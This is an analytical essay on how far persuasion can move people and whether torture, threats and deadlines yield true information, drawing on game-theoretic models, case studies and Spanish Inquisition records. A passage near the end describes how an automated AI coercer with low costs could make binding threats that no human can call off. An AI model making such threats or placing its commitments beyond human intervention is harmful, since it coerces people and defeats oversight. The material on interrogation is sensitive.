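# Persuasion, threats and torture: how far people can be moved, and what coercion obtains from them

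## What the questions mean and how they could be answered

Persuasion, payment and coercion are three common ways of getting people to do what they would not otherwise do. Psychologists and economists study persuasion and payment, often with experiments. Lawyers, historians and philosophers have done more of the work on coercion. It became a subject of wide public dispute after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on suspected terrorists.

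These subjects raise two factual questions. Is there a limit to how far a speaker can move a person, even if the speaker is far more capable than any human? And do torture, threats and deadlines reliably obtain true information or lasting compliance? Compliance here means doing or saying what someone demands, whether or not one's beliefs or wishes have changed. The questions belong together because the case for using one method to get something from another person depends on what other methods could achieve. For instance, some people who think about advanced AI argue that a very capable system would do better to change what its target wants or stands to gain than to make threats.

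### Persuasion, incentives and coercion

Suppose that only Ana knows the password to an encrypted drive, and Ben wants it. He could use persuasion, which means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, without threatening harm or offering a reward. For example, he might convince her that she ought to open the drive because it holds evidence of a fraud. If he made the fraud up, this would be dishonest but still persuasion in this broad sense. He could instead offer her an incentive, which is a benefit in return for an act, such as $10,000, safety or status. Or he could use coercion, by hurting her or threatening to.

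Kiener's *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates physical coercion, where force determines how a body moves, from volitional coercion, where a threat pushes the victim to act. If a fingerprint unlocked the drive, Ben could press Ana's finger to the reader. Force can hold her in a chair but cannot make her recall an eight-character password, so Ben has to influence her will to get it. The same is true of anything that exists only in someone's head.

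Most later accounts start from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry, Ben coerces Ana out of her silence if six things hold:

- he aims to stop her keeping silent;
- he communicates a claim to her;
- according to the claim, he will do something that makes silence less attractive to her than speaking;
- she finds the claim credible;
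- she speaks;
- part of her reason for speaking is to make the threatened consequence less likely.

On Nozick's account, Ana has been coerced only if she speaks, so coercion succeeds by definition. Most philosophers who have taken a side seem to agree with him. That definition may be sensible for deciding whether Ana deserves blame, but it is useless for finding out whether coercion works, since the answer would always be yes. For that purpose, the word has to cover failed attempts too.

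Threats can also be hard to tell from offers, because both have the form "I will do this if and only if you do that". The usual test is whether refusing would leave someone worse off than a baseline, some normal state of affairs. A robber who demands a wallet is making a threat, because people who keep their wallets normally come to no harm. A travel agent is making an offer, because a customer who refuses to pay simply goes without a holiday, as people who don't pay normally do. If Ben says he will pay Ana for the password and beat her if she stays silent, philosophers call the mixture a "throffer". By this test he is threatening her, because refusing would leave her worse off than normal.

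Nozick describes a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating in return for some service. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how people ought to be treated. Nozick uses the baseline that the slave would prefer, so he counts it as a threat. Interrogation raises the same difficulty. Suppose Ben has kept Ana in a cold room for a week and now promises her a blanket in return for the password. The philosopher David Zimmerman holds that an offer can coerce when the person making it is actively keeping the other from something better, as Ben is. Counting the blanket as an incentive would wrongly credit generosity with a result obtained by keeping Ana cold.

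The other awkward boundary is between persuasion and trade. Ben's offer of $10,000 is communication, and it works only if Ana believes him, but the reason it gives her to speak depends on Ben paying her. If he instead tells her, truthfully, that her employer rewards staff who report fraud, that is persuasion, because he is only pointing out something she already stood to gain. Without a distinction like this, asking how persuasive a speaker can be would amount to asking how much the speaker can pay.

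*Paying and Persuading* (2025), a paper in economic theory, makes a similar distinction and then lets an informed sender both persuade and pay. In its model, when the two parties deal with each other repeatedly, the sender pays only after exhausting the incentives that information alone can provide.

Warmth and respect can be part of persuasion, or they can be a reward. If Ben is friendly only while Ana keeps talking, his friendliness is a kind of reward. Rapport-based questioning, which seeks cooperation through respect, listening and open questions, counts as persuasion as long as the respect does not depend on the answers.

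### Four things a coercer may want

People who report that coercion "worked" can mean quite different things by it.

| Aim | In Ana's case | How Ben learns that he has succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| True information | She tells him the password | He tests the answer |
| A confession | She signs a statement that she stole files | He has her signature |
| A single act | She unlocks the drive in front of him | He sees it happen |
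| Lasting cooperation | She keeps the drive open to him for a year | He has to keep checking |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Torture* entry reports general agreement that torture involves deliberately inflicting extreme suffering. Interrogational torture is torture used to get information, rather than to punish, terrorise or force a confession.

A confession requires the least from the victim. Ben already knows the words he wants, and Ana can say them whether or not she took anything. If she didn't, her confession is false, but Ben may be unable to tell it from a true one. A method could draw a confession from every suspect and yield no information. The European witch hunts came close to this. Franklin points out in *Evidence Gained from Torture* (2009) that there were real traitors and heretics but no real witches, and tens of thousands of people died.

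To get information, Ben needs much more to go right. Ana must know the password, remember it correctly and decide to give him the real one. He must then recognise it as real, which interrogators do not always manage. Schiemann (2017), in *Tortured Logic*, notes that a true answer may look like a lie to an interrogator who trusts bad intelligence that contradicts it.

Forcing someone to perform a single act, such as handing over a wallet, takes only a few minutes of control, and it leaves little doubt about whether they complied. Lasting cooperation requires a threat that still holds when the person making it is asleep. If Ben forces Ana to give him a password on Monday, she can change it on Tuesday. So the success of street robbery is poor evidence that torture produces intelligence, and so is a high rate of confessions.

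### Checkable information

A password is an extreme case of checkable information, which the questioner can test soon and with little effort. The idea is old. Medieval jurists in continental Europe, whose law allowed torture when the evidence was already strong, knew that it could produce false confessions. Franklin writes that their remedy was to have the judge confirm the facts. If a prisoner confessed to burying the murder weapon under a particular tree, someone had to dig there to check.

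Franklin considers this essentially the right reply to the objection that people under torture will confess to anything. If interrogators seek only facts that they can check, and stop only when the check succeeds, what they obtain will tend to be reliable. Franklin means that it will be quite probably true, and so worth adding to other evidence, which is far below the standard of a criminal court. Franklin also concedes that the courts did not keep to the rule. They used torture mainly for crimes such as heresy, treason and witchcraft, where there was often nothing to find and the only check was what alleged accomplices said under torture.

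The rule protects against false answers much better than it protects people who have no answer. If Ana has forgotten the password, or Ben has seized the wrong woman, "I don't know" is true but she cannot prove it, so a procedure that ends only when a check succeeds will never end for her.

The form of the question matters too. Schiemann contrasts an open question, "what is the address of the safe house?", with a leading one that names the address and asks the prisoner to agree. An innocent prisoner doesn't know the answer to the open question but can say yes to the leading one, and the interrogator learns nothing new from that yes.

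Checkability is a matter of degree. A password can be tested in seconds, checking an address may require a raid, and a claim about who will attack next year may never be tested. Time pressure makes checking harder. A time-limited threat is one that the coercer will carry out unless the target complies by a stated moment, or one that the coercer makes because time is short. If Ben has an hour and the test takes two, he cannot check Ana's answer in time, so a lie from her only has to hold up for an hour.

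### Four ways in which persuasion might have a limit

One possible limit is on the size of the change. Researchers usually measure this by comparing people who received a message with a control group of similar people who did not. If 48% of those who received the message sign a petition and 40% of the control group do, the effect is 8 percentage points. When the outcome is a score, researchers often divide the shift by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much people's scores normally differ. A shift of 4 points on a scale with an SD of 20 is an effect of 0.2 SD.

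How long the change lasts is a separate question. Ana may agree at noon and regret it by evening. Her brief agreement is enough for someone who wants her password, but not for someone who wants her vote in three months.

There may also be beliefs and acts that no speaker can bring about. Ben might easily convince Ana that he works for the IT department, but be unable to persuade her to hand over a password that would send her brother to prison. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010), a review of the economic research, distinguishes models in which messages act on beliefs from models in which they act on preferences. Messages might be able to change one much more than the other. New facts could change Ana's mind about what is on the drive without changing her loyalty to her brother.

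Another question is how many people can be moved. A speaker who completely converts one listener in a hundred and has no effect on the rest has the same average effect as one who makes every listener one percentage point more likely to agree. For most purposes, these abilities are very different. A swindler can approach a thousand strangers and live off the ten who are fooled, but Ben has to persuade Ana in particular, so a method that works on one person in a hundred is unlikely to help him.

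In each of these senses, the limit could lie with the speaker or the listener. A more capable speaker will get further if today's speakers aren't very good, but better arguments will change nothing if Ana has stopped listening or already agrees. A trial that uses only today's speakers can measure how far they get, but we can't tell from it which kind of limit stopped them.

### What a fair test needs

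Suppose captors torture 100 people for passwords. Twenty give the right one, 50 give a wrong one and 30 give nothing, some of them because they never knew it. Ordinary questioning of 100 similar people would have produced 25 right answers and 5 wrong ones. A defender of torture could truthfully cite the 20 successes, even though questioning would have produced more right answers and far fewer wrong ones. A fair test therefore has to compare methods on similar people and count false answers and failures as well as true answers.

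Schiemann bases a fuller standard on what torture's defenders promise. Torture must produce clear and valuable information often, relative to its other results, including lies and silence. It must be infrequent, spare both the innocent and those who have already told everything, and not go much beyond the minimum severity needed to get valuable information. Franklin uses a lower standard, asking whether experienced interrogators "often or sometimes" obtain reliable information this way. Some of their disagreement comes from this difference. A handful of good cases is enough to show that torture sometimes yields the truth, but showing that a programme of torture could do what its supporters claim would take far more evidence.

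The CIA's programme shows how hard it is to make the comparison afterwards. In its reply to a Senate committee's study, the CIA (2013) fully agreed that it had never comprehensively analysed whether its techniques worked. Its officers had relied on their own "before and after" observations, which cannot rule out that a prisoner who talked on the tenth day would have done so anyway. The reply lists the obstacles to a better assessment. Detainees differed in personality, commitment and the importance of what they were hiding. Nobody could isolate one technique from an experience designed to induce compliance from the moment of capture. A control group was impractical, and federal policy protects human subjects. The agency maintained that its interrogations had produced valuable intelligence, but it took no position on whether it could have obtained the same intelligence without the techniques,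 calling the answer unknowable.

### Why nobody may run the experiment

Researchers on persuasion can meet much of this standard because they can randomly assign who receives a message, but researchers may not randomly assign people to be tortured. Volunteers would not be in a prisoner's position, because they must be free to stop the session at any time. To measure the rate of false answers, researchers would also have to torture people they knew did not have the information.

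Recording which methods work during interrogations that are happening anyway raises the same problem. A spokesperson for Physicians for Human Rights told Boing Boing (2010) that even wanting to know whether harsh methods work better than rapport-building would turn an interrogation into research, which should have gone before a review board for human subjects. The spokesperson also thought effectiveness irrelevant to the legal and moral issues, and it is true that no finding about what torture obtains would settle whether anyone may use it.

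Bloche, in *Toward a Science of Torture?* (2017), concludes that science cannot determine whether torture works better than lawful interrogation, because rigorous comparison is impossible and attempting it would be plainly unethical. Rival anecdotes have driven the debate instead. Bloche adds that no evidence shows torture to be more effective, and that there is some reason to think interviews based on the psychology of persuasion and memory work best.

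*Torturing Without a Parachute* (2018), a reply in the same law review, objects that Bloche treats one kind of science as the only kind. It argues that by Bloche's standard even parachutes would need a randomised clinical trial. Geologists do not test plate tectonics directly, and epidemiologists can study how HIV spreads without infecting people on purpose. The point about method is sound, but the parachute comparison is too favourable, because a parachute's effect is so large and easy to understand that a trial would add almost nothing. The difference between two ways of questioning a prisoner could be modest, and a biased selection of cases could hide it much more easily. The reply concludes flatly that "Torture does not work", but its own description of science as a matter of probabilities fits the indirect evidence better.

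Bias is a worry. Franklin finds a "suspiciously high correlation" between thinking torture ethical and thinking it effective, and would be more convinced by experts who thought it useful but forbidden, or permissible but useless, though there are very few of them.

That leaves several kinds of indirect evidence, each with its own defects. Archives and survivors' accounts concern real torture, but states keep many of the records secret. Experimenters can control the conditions but can inflict only mild pain. In one study that The Journalist's Resource describes, volunteers in a cold-water test became more likely to give false information as the water got colder. This result is suggestive, but the test was very different from torture in custody. Robbery and extortion provide many cases, but in most of them people hand something over rather than reveal what they know. With a mathematical model,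 researchers can study innocent prisoners as easily as guilty ones without hurting anyone, but the conclusions depend on assumptions about what captors and captives want and what they know about each other.

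## What game theory says about extracting information by threat

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions in which each person's best choice depends on what others will do. It suits interrogation under threat because a suspect's reasons for talking depend on what she expects the questioner to do next, and his reasons for continuing depend on how he interprets her silence. *Torture and the Commitment Problem* (Baliga and Ely, 2016) models a questioner with several advantages that real ones often lack. He wants only information, he can test every answer, and a suspect who knows something can always prove it. Even in this model, torture is usually worth much less to him than its defenders suppose.

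### The model, and what a binding plan would achieve

Suppose that Ben is looking for 100 weapons caches, and that Ana knows where they are with probability μ. In each period Ben can demand some locations, and if Ana refuses, he tortures her for that period. This lowers her payoff by Δ and his by c, which can stand for moral distaste, the risk of prosecution or the time he could have spent on another suspect. Her pain affects his payoff only through c. The unit of payoff is the value of one location, which is worth as much to Ana to keep as to Ben to get.

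Suppose first that Ben can bind himself to a complete plan, announced in advance, to torture Ana for 100 periods unless she gives him everything, and to leave her alone if she does. Let μ = 0.6 and c = Δ = 1, with enough time for all 100 periods. Ana loses 100 whether she holds out or talks, so if she knows the locations she may as well talk. Out of 100 suspects in her position, the 60 who know something give up 6,000 units in total, and Ben loses 4,000 by torturing the other 40 for 100 periods each. His net gain is 2,000, or 20 per suspect. In general, if an informed suspect knows x units and there is enough time, Ben's expected gain per suspect is x(μ − (1−μ)c/Δ). If that figure is negative, he does best to torture nobody.

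Under this plan, everyone who knows anything talks immediately, so a suspect who refuses even once must be innocent. Ben must still torture her for 100 periods, because the threat works on suspects who know something only if he would carry it out against anyone who refuses.

### The promise to stop and the threat to go on

Real questioners can change their minds. If Ben decides again at the start of each period, he will want to abandon both halves of his plan. Economists call this a commitment problem, meaning that a threat or promise fails because the person who made it will have reason not to keep it.

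When Ana gives up one location to end the pain, she also shows that she is the right woman and that there are 99 more to take, so Ben has more reason to threaten her. This is the ratchet effect, in which giving something up invites further demands. In regulation, for example, a company that reveals how cheaply it can produce may lead the regulator to lower its prices. If Ana expects this, she may decide to reveal nothing. Baliga and Ely consider the case where there is no fixed end date and one period of torture is less bad for her than losing all her information soon. They prove that there is then always an equilibrium (a stable set of mutual expectations) in which she refuses every demand. Ben knows this and never tortures her, so the option of torture gains him nothing, however much she knows.

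Both sides' training manuals reflect the problem. An al-Qaeda manual that Baliga and Ely quote warns captives that giving up a little information will bring more torture. A CIA manual advises interrogators to ease the pressure after a confession and present the relief as lasting for as long as the prisoner cooperates. The manuals are good evidence of what the trainers believed, but weaker evidence of how prisoners behave.

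The threat to continue torture fails for a different reason. Marginal Revolution's *Jeff Ely on torture and commitment* (2010) summarizes the argument. If torture gets quick concessions from people who know something, the questioner will soon give up on anyone who has not conceded. But then a person who knows something can wait for the questioner to give up, so there are no quick concessions.

### Why torture ends after a few periods

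Baliga and Ely turn this reasoning into a limit. Suppose Ana faces j more periods of torture if she stays silent. She would suffer jΔ, so she will give up at most jΔ to avoid it. If she doesn't talk, Ben pays c. The period is worth his while only if the chance that she talks is at least c/(jΔ + c). But when she might have talked and didn't, Ben has to lower his estimate of the probability that she knows anything, by at least (1−μ) times that chance. The estimate started at μ and cannot go below zero, so there is room for only so many periods. Torture lasts at most K periods, where K is the largest k for which

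(1−μ) × [c/(Δ+c) + c/(2Δ+c) + … + c/(kΔ+c)] ≤ μ.

With the numbers above, the left side reaches 0.58 after five terms and 0.64 after six, so K = 5. Ana will not give up more than the suffering she avoids, so Ben can get at most KΔ, which is 5 units. The formula does not include x, the amount she knows, so the cap would still be 5 if she knew a thousand locations.

Baliga and Ely call KΔ a crude bound and also give a sharper one, which for these numbers is 0.2, a hundredth of the value of the binding plan. Ben will carry out a last period of torture only if at least half of those still silent know something. Of the 100 suspects, 40 know nothing and always stay silent, so in a two-period plan 40 of the 60 who do know something must hold out through the first period, and only 20 can talk. Those 20 give him 2 units each, 40 in all, but torturing the other 80 costs him 80. The last period breaks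 even, so he loses 40 units overall. With a single period, all 60 give up 1 unit each and torturing the other 40 costs him 40, which leaves him 20 units, or 0.2 per suspect.

K also stays the same when the periods get shorter. If Ben reconsiders twice as often, each period hurts Ana half as much, but he can still sustain only five of them, so the cap falls from 5 to 2.5. The value of torture approaches zero as the time between decisions does. Ben gains from torture only because he cannot change his mind during a period. Small payments for information do not have this weakness if the payer cannot turn to torture instead.

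A password is even harder to extract in this model, because half a password is useless. In the last period, Ana would lose Δ by refusing and the whole secret by telling, so she refuses if the secret matters more to her than one period of torture. Ben then has no reason to torture her in the last period, so he has no reason to do so in the period before, and so on back to the start.

### Why a known deadline makes things worse

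The standard defence of torture imagines a bomb that will go off at a known time. Baliga and Ely find that such a deadline lowers the most Ben can hope to obtain, although the urgency might be expected to strengthen his resolve and make Ana more afraid of him.

Part of the reason is what happens after Ana talks. With no deadline, she and Ben may both expect her to make one concession and then refuse everything else, in which case he has nothing to gain by continuing. A deadline rules this out. In the final period he can certainly force one more unit out of a suspect he knows to be informed, so he can also force one out in the period before, and so on backwards. If Ana talks when 50 periods remain, she will give up 50 units. She will do this only if silence would be as bad for her, so the torture, once it begins in earnest, has to run without a break until the end. Ben cannot credibly keep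 that up for long against someone who may know nothing. He has to wait until the deadline is near, and information that arrives late may be worth less.

The deadline also makes him more willing to pause, because he can still count on getting something at the last moment. Without a deadline, a pause may convince Ana that he has finished for good, so he continues as long as he expects at least to break even. Once there is a deadline, he continues only if he expects to gain more than by waiting, so he must be more confident that Ana knows something. His confidence stays that high only if informed suspects hold out more often.

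When c = 1, the deadline makes no difference to the example, apart from any cost of delay, because Ben can profitably use only one period in either case. The two cases differ when torture costs him less. If c = 0.1 and everything else stays the same, the sharper bound without a deadline is about 33 units when delay costs nothing, while the value with a known deadline is about 3.

A deadline does give Ben some certainty. Without one, he may get nothing because Ana refuses everything for fear of the ratchet. Near a deadline, she knows he has little time to take more, so he can expect a small amount if she is likely enough to know something. Even this calculation overstates what he would get, because the model assumes he can check answers instantly and without effort.

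Permission to use harsher methods can hurt Ben too. Suppose two periods remain before the deadline and the method he may use inflicts a loss of 1 on Ana per period. She will lose 2 whether she talks or holds out, so she may talk. Now suppose he may also use a method that inflicts a loss of 3 on her per period and a disproportionately large loss on him. Once she has talked, he knows she is informed and will switch to the harsher method, so she loses 1 + 3 = 4. If she holds out, he is less sure she is informed and keeps to the milder method, so she still loses only 2. She therefore stays silent.

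### Recognising a true answer

All of this assumes that Ben can tell a true location from a false one. The economist Koppl (2005) argues in *Epistemic Systems* that torture cannot extract information unless the questioner can recognise the truth when he hears it and can credibly promise to stop once he has heard it. If Ben can't recognise the truth, telling it reduces Ana's pain no more than a plausible lie would, and she prefers to lie. Koppl cites a prisoner in Chile who named the nuns and priests who had sheltered her. Her interrogators, who were devout, did not believe her and went on torturing her.

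One way around this is to compare two prisoners' answers. If they had no chance to agree on a story, their answers will probably match only if both tell the truth. But the prisoners still have to believe that matching answers will end the torture, and Koppl expects that any group facing this method would soon prepare its stories in advance.

A correspondent objected to Koppl that a questioner who wants an address can go to the one he is given, and resume the torture if he finds nothing. Koppl replied that such cases are rare and that an organised group can move before the questioner arrives. This reply is reasonable for a safe house but much weaker for an encrypted drive that Ben already holds, because Ana's friends can no longer change the password.

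Franklin argues that checkable answers can be reliable and gives several real cases. In October 1994 Hamas abducted an Israeli soldier, Nachshon Wachsman, and threatened to kill him within days. Israeli interrogators captured the driver of the car used in the abduction and learned where Wachsman was. The location was right, though he died in the rescue raid. Yitzhak Rabin, who authorised the raid, later implied that the interrogators had gone beyond the official guidelines, which already allowed some force. In a US case, police used violence on a kidnapper until he correctly told them where he was holding a taxi driver. Franklin contrasts these cases with that of Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, an al-Qaeda prisoner who said that Iraq had trained the group in chemical and biological weapons, a claim that interrogators could not check by going to an address. Al-Libi later said that he had made it up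 under torture.

The cases support Franklin's modest thesis that torture sometimes yields the truth. They cannot show how often, because, as Franklin acknowledges, most such accounts come from torturers and the people who authorised them, who may choose what to release. The two successes also share unusual features. The captors had strong grounds to think their prisoner knew the answer, so μ was close to 1, and at μ = 0.99 the formula for K sets no practical limit. They also wanted only one fact, so they had less reason to continue once they had it. Koppl accepts a similar case, in which German police threatened a kidnapper who had been giving them false locations. He then gave them the true one, but the boy was already dead.

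The driver's case also fits poorly with Baliga and Ely's model. A single location is much like a password, and the model implies that a suspect will keep it secret if doing so matters more to him than avoiding one period of torture. The driver talked, perhaps because he cared more about avoiding another hour of pain than about keeping the secret, or perhaps because people in such pain do not reason backwards from the last period. The model is better at showing how much information a programme of torture could get from calculating opponents than at predicting what one terrified man will do.

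When the interrogator and the prisoner are both calculating, checking answers is not enough. In Baliga and Ely's model, the interrogator can check everything he is told and is never fooled, but he still learns little because the prisoner believes neither his threat to continue the torture nor his promise to stop.

### Interrogators who misjudge what they hear

The political scientist Schiemann models an interrogation with more uncertainty. The detainee may be cooperative (willing to talk if that will spare him), resistant or innocent. He does not know whether the interrogator is pragmatic or sadistic, and she does not know whether he has told her everything. The model has eight possible outcomes, and the interrogator gets complete information in two of them. In both, she must be willing to torture an innocent detainee who has nothing to tell her. In one of the two, she also keeps torturing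 a detainee who has told her everything, because she thinks he is holding something back. In seven of the eight outcomes, she tortures somebody or would do so if she faced a particular type of detainee.

Schiemann concludes from the two successes in eight outcomes that torture works about one time in four, but this does not follow, because the outcomes need not be equally likely. Schiemann also compares the ranges of beliefs that would lead to each outcome, but that gives a probability only if interrogators' beliefs are spread evenly over those ranges, and there is no reason to think they are.

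Other parts of the argument do not depend on counting. The interrogator has to make silence dangerous for everyone, including the innocent, because otherwise the guilty could safely stay silent. She also cannot change what a secret is worth, so if the detainee resists, she can only increase the pain. Schiemann (2012), in *Interrogational Torture*, had already used a formal model to reach the same conclusion, that the information is unreliable but interrogators are likely to use torture often and harshly.

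That article proposed that a model's outcomes could substitute for the data nobody has. *Torture Is Not a Game* (Howes 2012) challenges whether game theory can determine if torture works. The challenge is fair with respect to frequencies, because a model cannot measure how many prisoners tell the truth. A model can still show that the promises made for a programme are inconsistent, for example that it cannot both frighten the guilty and spare the innocent.

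Two comments published with Schiemann's 2017 paper draw on experience of real interrogations. The psychologists Laurence and Emily Alison note that defenders of the CIA programme claimed prisoners talked after the torture, to avoid a repetition, rather than during it. This still relies on a threat of future pain, and the Alisons point out that the prisoner has no guarantee that talking will prevent it.

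Glenn Carle, a former CIA officer who interrogated a senior detainee, describes a response to silence that the models leave out. When his prisoner could not answer a question, Carle often thought that the man did not know. But Carle had been told that the lack of an answer proved the man was withholding it, and that the pressure should increase. In Baliga and Ely's model, silence always makes the questioner less sure that he has the right person, and the limit K depends on this. Carle's is only one officer's account, but if silence makes the questioner more sure, he never reaches the limit. An organisation that thinks this way has a very believable threat to continue, and it will carry out that threat on people who know nothing.

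### When coercion costs the coercer little

The bound also depends on c. The figures below follow from Baliga and Ely's formulas, with μ = 0.6, Δ = 1, x = 100 and enough time for 100 periods.

| Cost to Ben of one period (c) | Value of a binding plan | Most periods the formula allows (K) | Value with a known deadline and no binding plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 56 | about 2.1 million | about 3 |
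| 0.01 | 59.6 | about 10^65 | about 31 |

Cutting the cost to a tenth raises K from 5 to roughly two million, which is no limit for someone who knows only 100 things. The deadline result weakens less, though at c = 0.01 Ben gets more than half of what a binding plan would give him. Anyone who cites Baliga and Ely to show that torture cannot be worthwhile therefore assumes that its cost to the torturer is high, because of conscience, law or a shortage of time and staff. A regime with none of these constraints could easily make its threat to continue the torture believable.

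The promise to stop does not get easier to keep as c falls. With no fixed deadline, the equilibrium in which Ana refuses everything for fear of the ratchet exists at any positive c, though it is not the only one. Schiemann's model suggests that a low c makes this problem worse, since an interrogator who loses nothing by continuing will do so on a slight suspicion that there is more to learn. Baliga and Ely examine the extreme case, a specialist who mildly enjoys torture. He will certainly go on, so an informed suspect can reveal everything. But she has to release the information slowly so that she has some left to trade for a pause, and he tortures her in every period when he is not collecting it. His employer can also dismiss him at any moment, and if Ana expects the employer to step in once she has held out for a while, the specialist's enthusiasm will not frighten her into talking.

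An automated coercer might resemble this specialist. It need not feel distaste or get tired, and it could deal with many people at once, so c could be very low. It might also be harder to call off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that giving AI agents the ability to commit themselves could help them cooperate but may also let them make credible threats. It adds that such commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to a machine. Doing so would remove the weakness in Baliga and Ely's specialist, whose employer can always change his mind.

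Faster thinking, by contrast, weakens a machine's threat if the machine isn't bound to its plan. A machine that reconsiders its plan a thousand times as often as Ben has periods a thousandth as long. In the deadline case with c = 0.1, this reduces the value of its threat from about 3 units to about 0.003. The value of a machine's threat therefore depends heavily on whether the machine can bind itself and whether its target can see that it has, as well as on its costs and speed.

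Showing this to the target may be the hardest part. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), existing ways for AI agents to make conditional commitments require them to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. A frightened person in a cell could not read the code, as another program might, and would have no way of knowing whether the code on the screen was the code in control.

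Reputation could make the promise to stop more believable. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024), a theoretical paper about contracts rather than coercion, studies someone who deals with many informed people at once. If she exploits those who have already revealed what they know, nobody else will reveal anything, so she has a reason to keep her word. Baliga and Ely doubt that this can work for torture, because it happens in secret and prisoners cannot find out how earlier ones were treated. A coercer who openly threatened thousands of people would not have that problem, as long as the victims could see that those who complied were left alone.

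## Archives and survivor testimony on torture

A model of interrogation can show only what calculating people would do, so learning what frightened people did requires records of real interrogations. Good records are rare. Everything Is Horrible's *Does Torture Work?*, a review of recent research, points out that most institutions hide them because they make torturers look bad and could help prosecutors. Most US records of torture in Iraq are classified, and scholars cannot see the French records from Algiers either. The political scientist Darius Rejali, who tried to trace every modern torture technique to its origin, found that many of the Gestapo's papers had disappeared and had to reconstruct what the Nazi secret police did from survivors' stories.

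The available accounts of what torture obtains are a biased sample. In *Torture and Democracy*, a talk about his book of the same name, Rejali (2008) describes meeting a Second World War veteran whose unit had put a knife to a German soldier's throat and asked where the other soldiers were. The answer was more or less right. Rejali told the veteran that he would be dead if it had been wrong. Soldiers killed in an ambush because a prisoner lied cannot report the lie. Survivors' accounts may be biased in the opposite direction, since a man who gave up his friends has good reason to say that he kept quiet.

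### The records of the Spanish Inquisition

The Spanish Inquisition, a church court that pursued heretics from the fifteenth century to the early nineteenth, had no wish to hide its use of torture, and its scribes wrote down what the prisoner said during each session, including the screams. The political scientist Ron Hassner read many hundreds of the Inquisition's manuscripts for his book *Anatomy of Torture* (2022).

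*The Spanish Inquisition and the Effectiveness of Torture* (2020), a blog post about an earlier article by Hassner, describes two sets of records. One is a manuscript listing 1,046 cases that the court in Toledo heard between 1575 and 1610. The other covers an investigation of secret Jews in Mexico between 1596 and 1601. The suspects there were conversos, people from Jewish families that had converted to Christianity. The court could not prove their beliefs, so it looked for practices such as lighting Sabbath candles or fasting on Yom Kippur. Other people might have witnessed these practices, so some of the accusations could be checked.

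The court slowly built a case before bringing in a suspect, told the prisoner nothing about the charges, and demanded the truth. A prisoner who said nothing went back to the cell, sometimes for years. If the inquisitors decided on torture, they usually still asked no specific questions, because they knew a leading question could produce the answer they wanted to hear.

Hassner tested the reliability of statements made under torture by comparing them with the testimony of witnesses the court had not tortured. In Mexico City in May 1596, for example, Pedro Rodríguez Saz at first insisted that the witnesses against him were lying. After a second turn of the cord around his arms, he described a Jewish fast at Manuel de Lucena's house. He listed who was there, said he could not remember whether one woman had come, and added that he had eaten fish, garbanzos, eggs and fruit afterwards. If a witness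 who had not been tortured had separately described the same gathering, that would be good evidence that Rodríguez Saz was telling the truth.

According to the article's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Spanish Inquisition and the learning curve*, the two kinds of witness often agreed about collaborators, locations, events and practices, and Hassner concludes that the information was often reliable.

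The test has two weaknesses. The witnesses in the comparison group were not tortured, but they were still coerced. Many were prisoners of the same court and knew what it could do to them. The test also works best on information that the court could have obtained without torture, because a statement that nobody else made can't be compared with other testimony. It therefore tells us less about how far an interrogator could trust a name that first came up under torture.

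Such names seem to have been rare. In the trials of twelve members of the Mexican community, which Hassner sets out in order of date, torture produced no new names. The court tortured people only late in the process, after most of the group had cooperated, and it had already heard about each of them from several others.

One of the twelve was Lucena's aunt, Violante Rodríguez. Three people had told the court about her before her arrest in April 1595, and more did so during her first nine months in prison. She refused to name anybody. In January 1596 the inquisitors tortured her, and she incriminated five people, including her daughter. Torture got her to reveal something she had withheld for nine months, but it only confirmed what the court had already heard.

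The inquisitors did not expect much more than that. They thought torture a poor way to find new information, and they distrusted what it produced. A set of their rules printed in Madrid in 1630, described by History News Network, required a prisoner to repeat a confession in full two or three days after the torture. Hassner argues that even these modest results depended on the court's patience and organisation, and that nobody can get reliable intelligence from quick, improvised torture driven by anger and fear. To imitate the Inquisition, a modern state would need a large bureaucracy that tortured thousands of people from all walks of life, and it would mostly confirm what it already suspected.

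### Why the Toledo figures are misleading

The Toledo court tortured 123 of its 1,046 suspects. About 36 of those tortured (29%) confessed, compared with about 388 (42%) of the 923 who were not. This difference of 13 percentage points alone does not show that torture made people less likely to confess.

The figures don't support that, because the court did not choose at random whom to torture. It tortured people who had refused to confess despite what it considered strong evidence. Those who confessed early were unlikely to be tortured, so most of them count towards the 42%. The 123 were largely people on whom questioning and prison had already failed. In the same way, patients in intensive care die more often than other patients, even if intensive care saves lives.

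We can't tell from the manuscript how much torture raised the confession rate among the 123, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without it. If almost none would have confessed, torture raised their rate from near zero to 29%. But many might have confessed anyway after another year in a cell.

About 87 people, seven in ten of those tortured, did not confess. They were probably a mix of guilty and innocent. If so, torture failed to make some guilty people confess, even after the court had spent months or years preparing its case, and the court tortured some innocent people who had nothing to tell it, despite taking unusual care over its evidence.

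The confessions all matched what the court already knew closely enough to lead to a conviction. This is limited evidence that they were true, because the people who judged the match had already thought the prisoner guilty enough to torture.

### Whether the confessed heresy was real

The historian François Soyer (2017) takes a much darker view of the same institution. He writes that inquisitors in Spain and Portugal assumed guilt, asked leading questions and often believed in conspiracies that did not exist. Prisoners knew that the court wanted a confession and the names of other heretics, and many eventually supplied both.

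This contradicts Hassner's account of the questioning, though practice may well have differed between courts and periods. Even when an inquisitor asked nothing, a prisoner could infer what he suspected. For example, a woman from a converso family, arrested by the Inquisition and told to confess the truth, could guess that she was suspected of practising Judaism.

Soyer also finds that the rule requiring prisoners to repeat their confessions protected them less than it seems to. The court treated a torture session as suspended until the prisoner confirmed what he had said, so if he took it back, the torture could start again.

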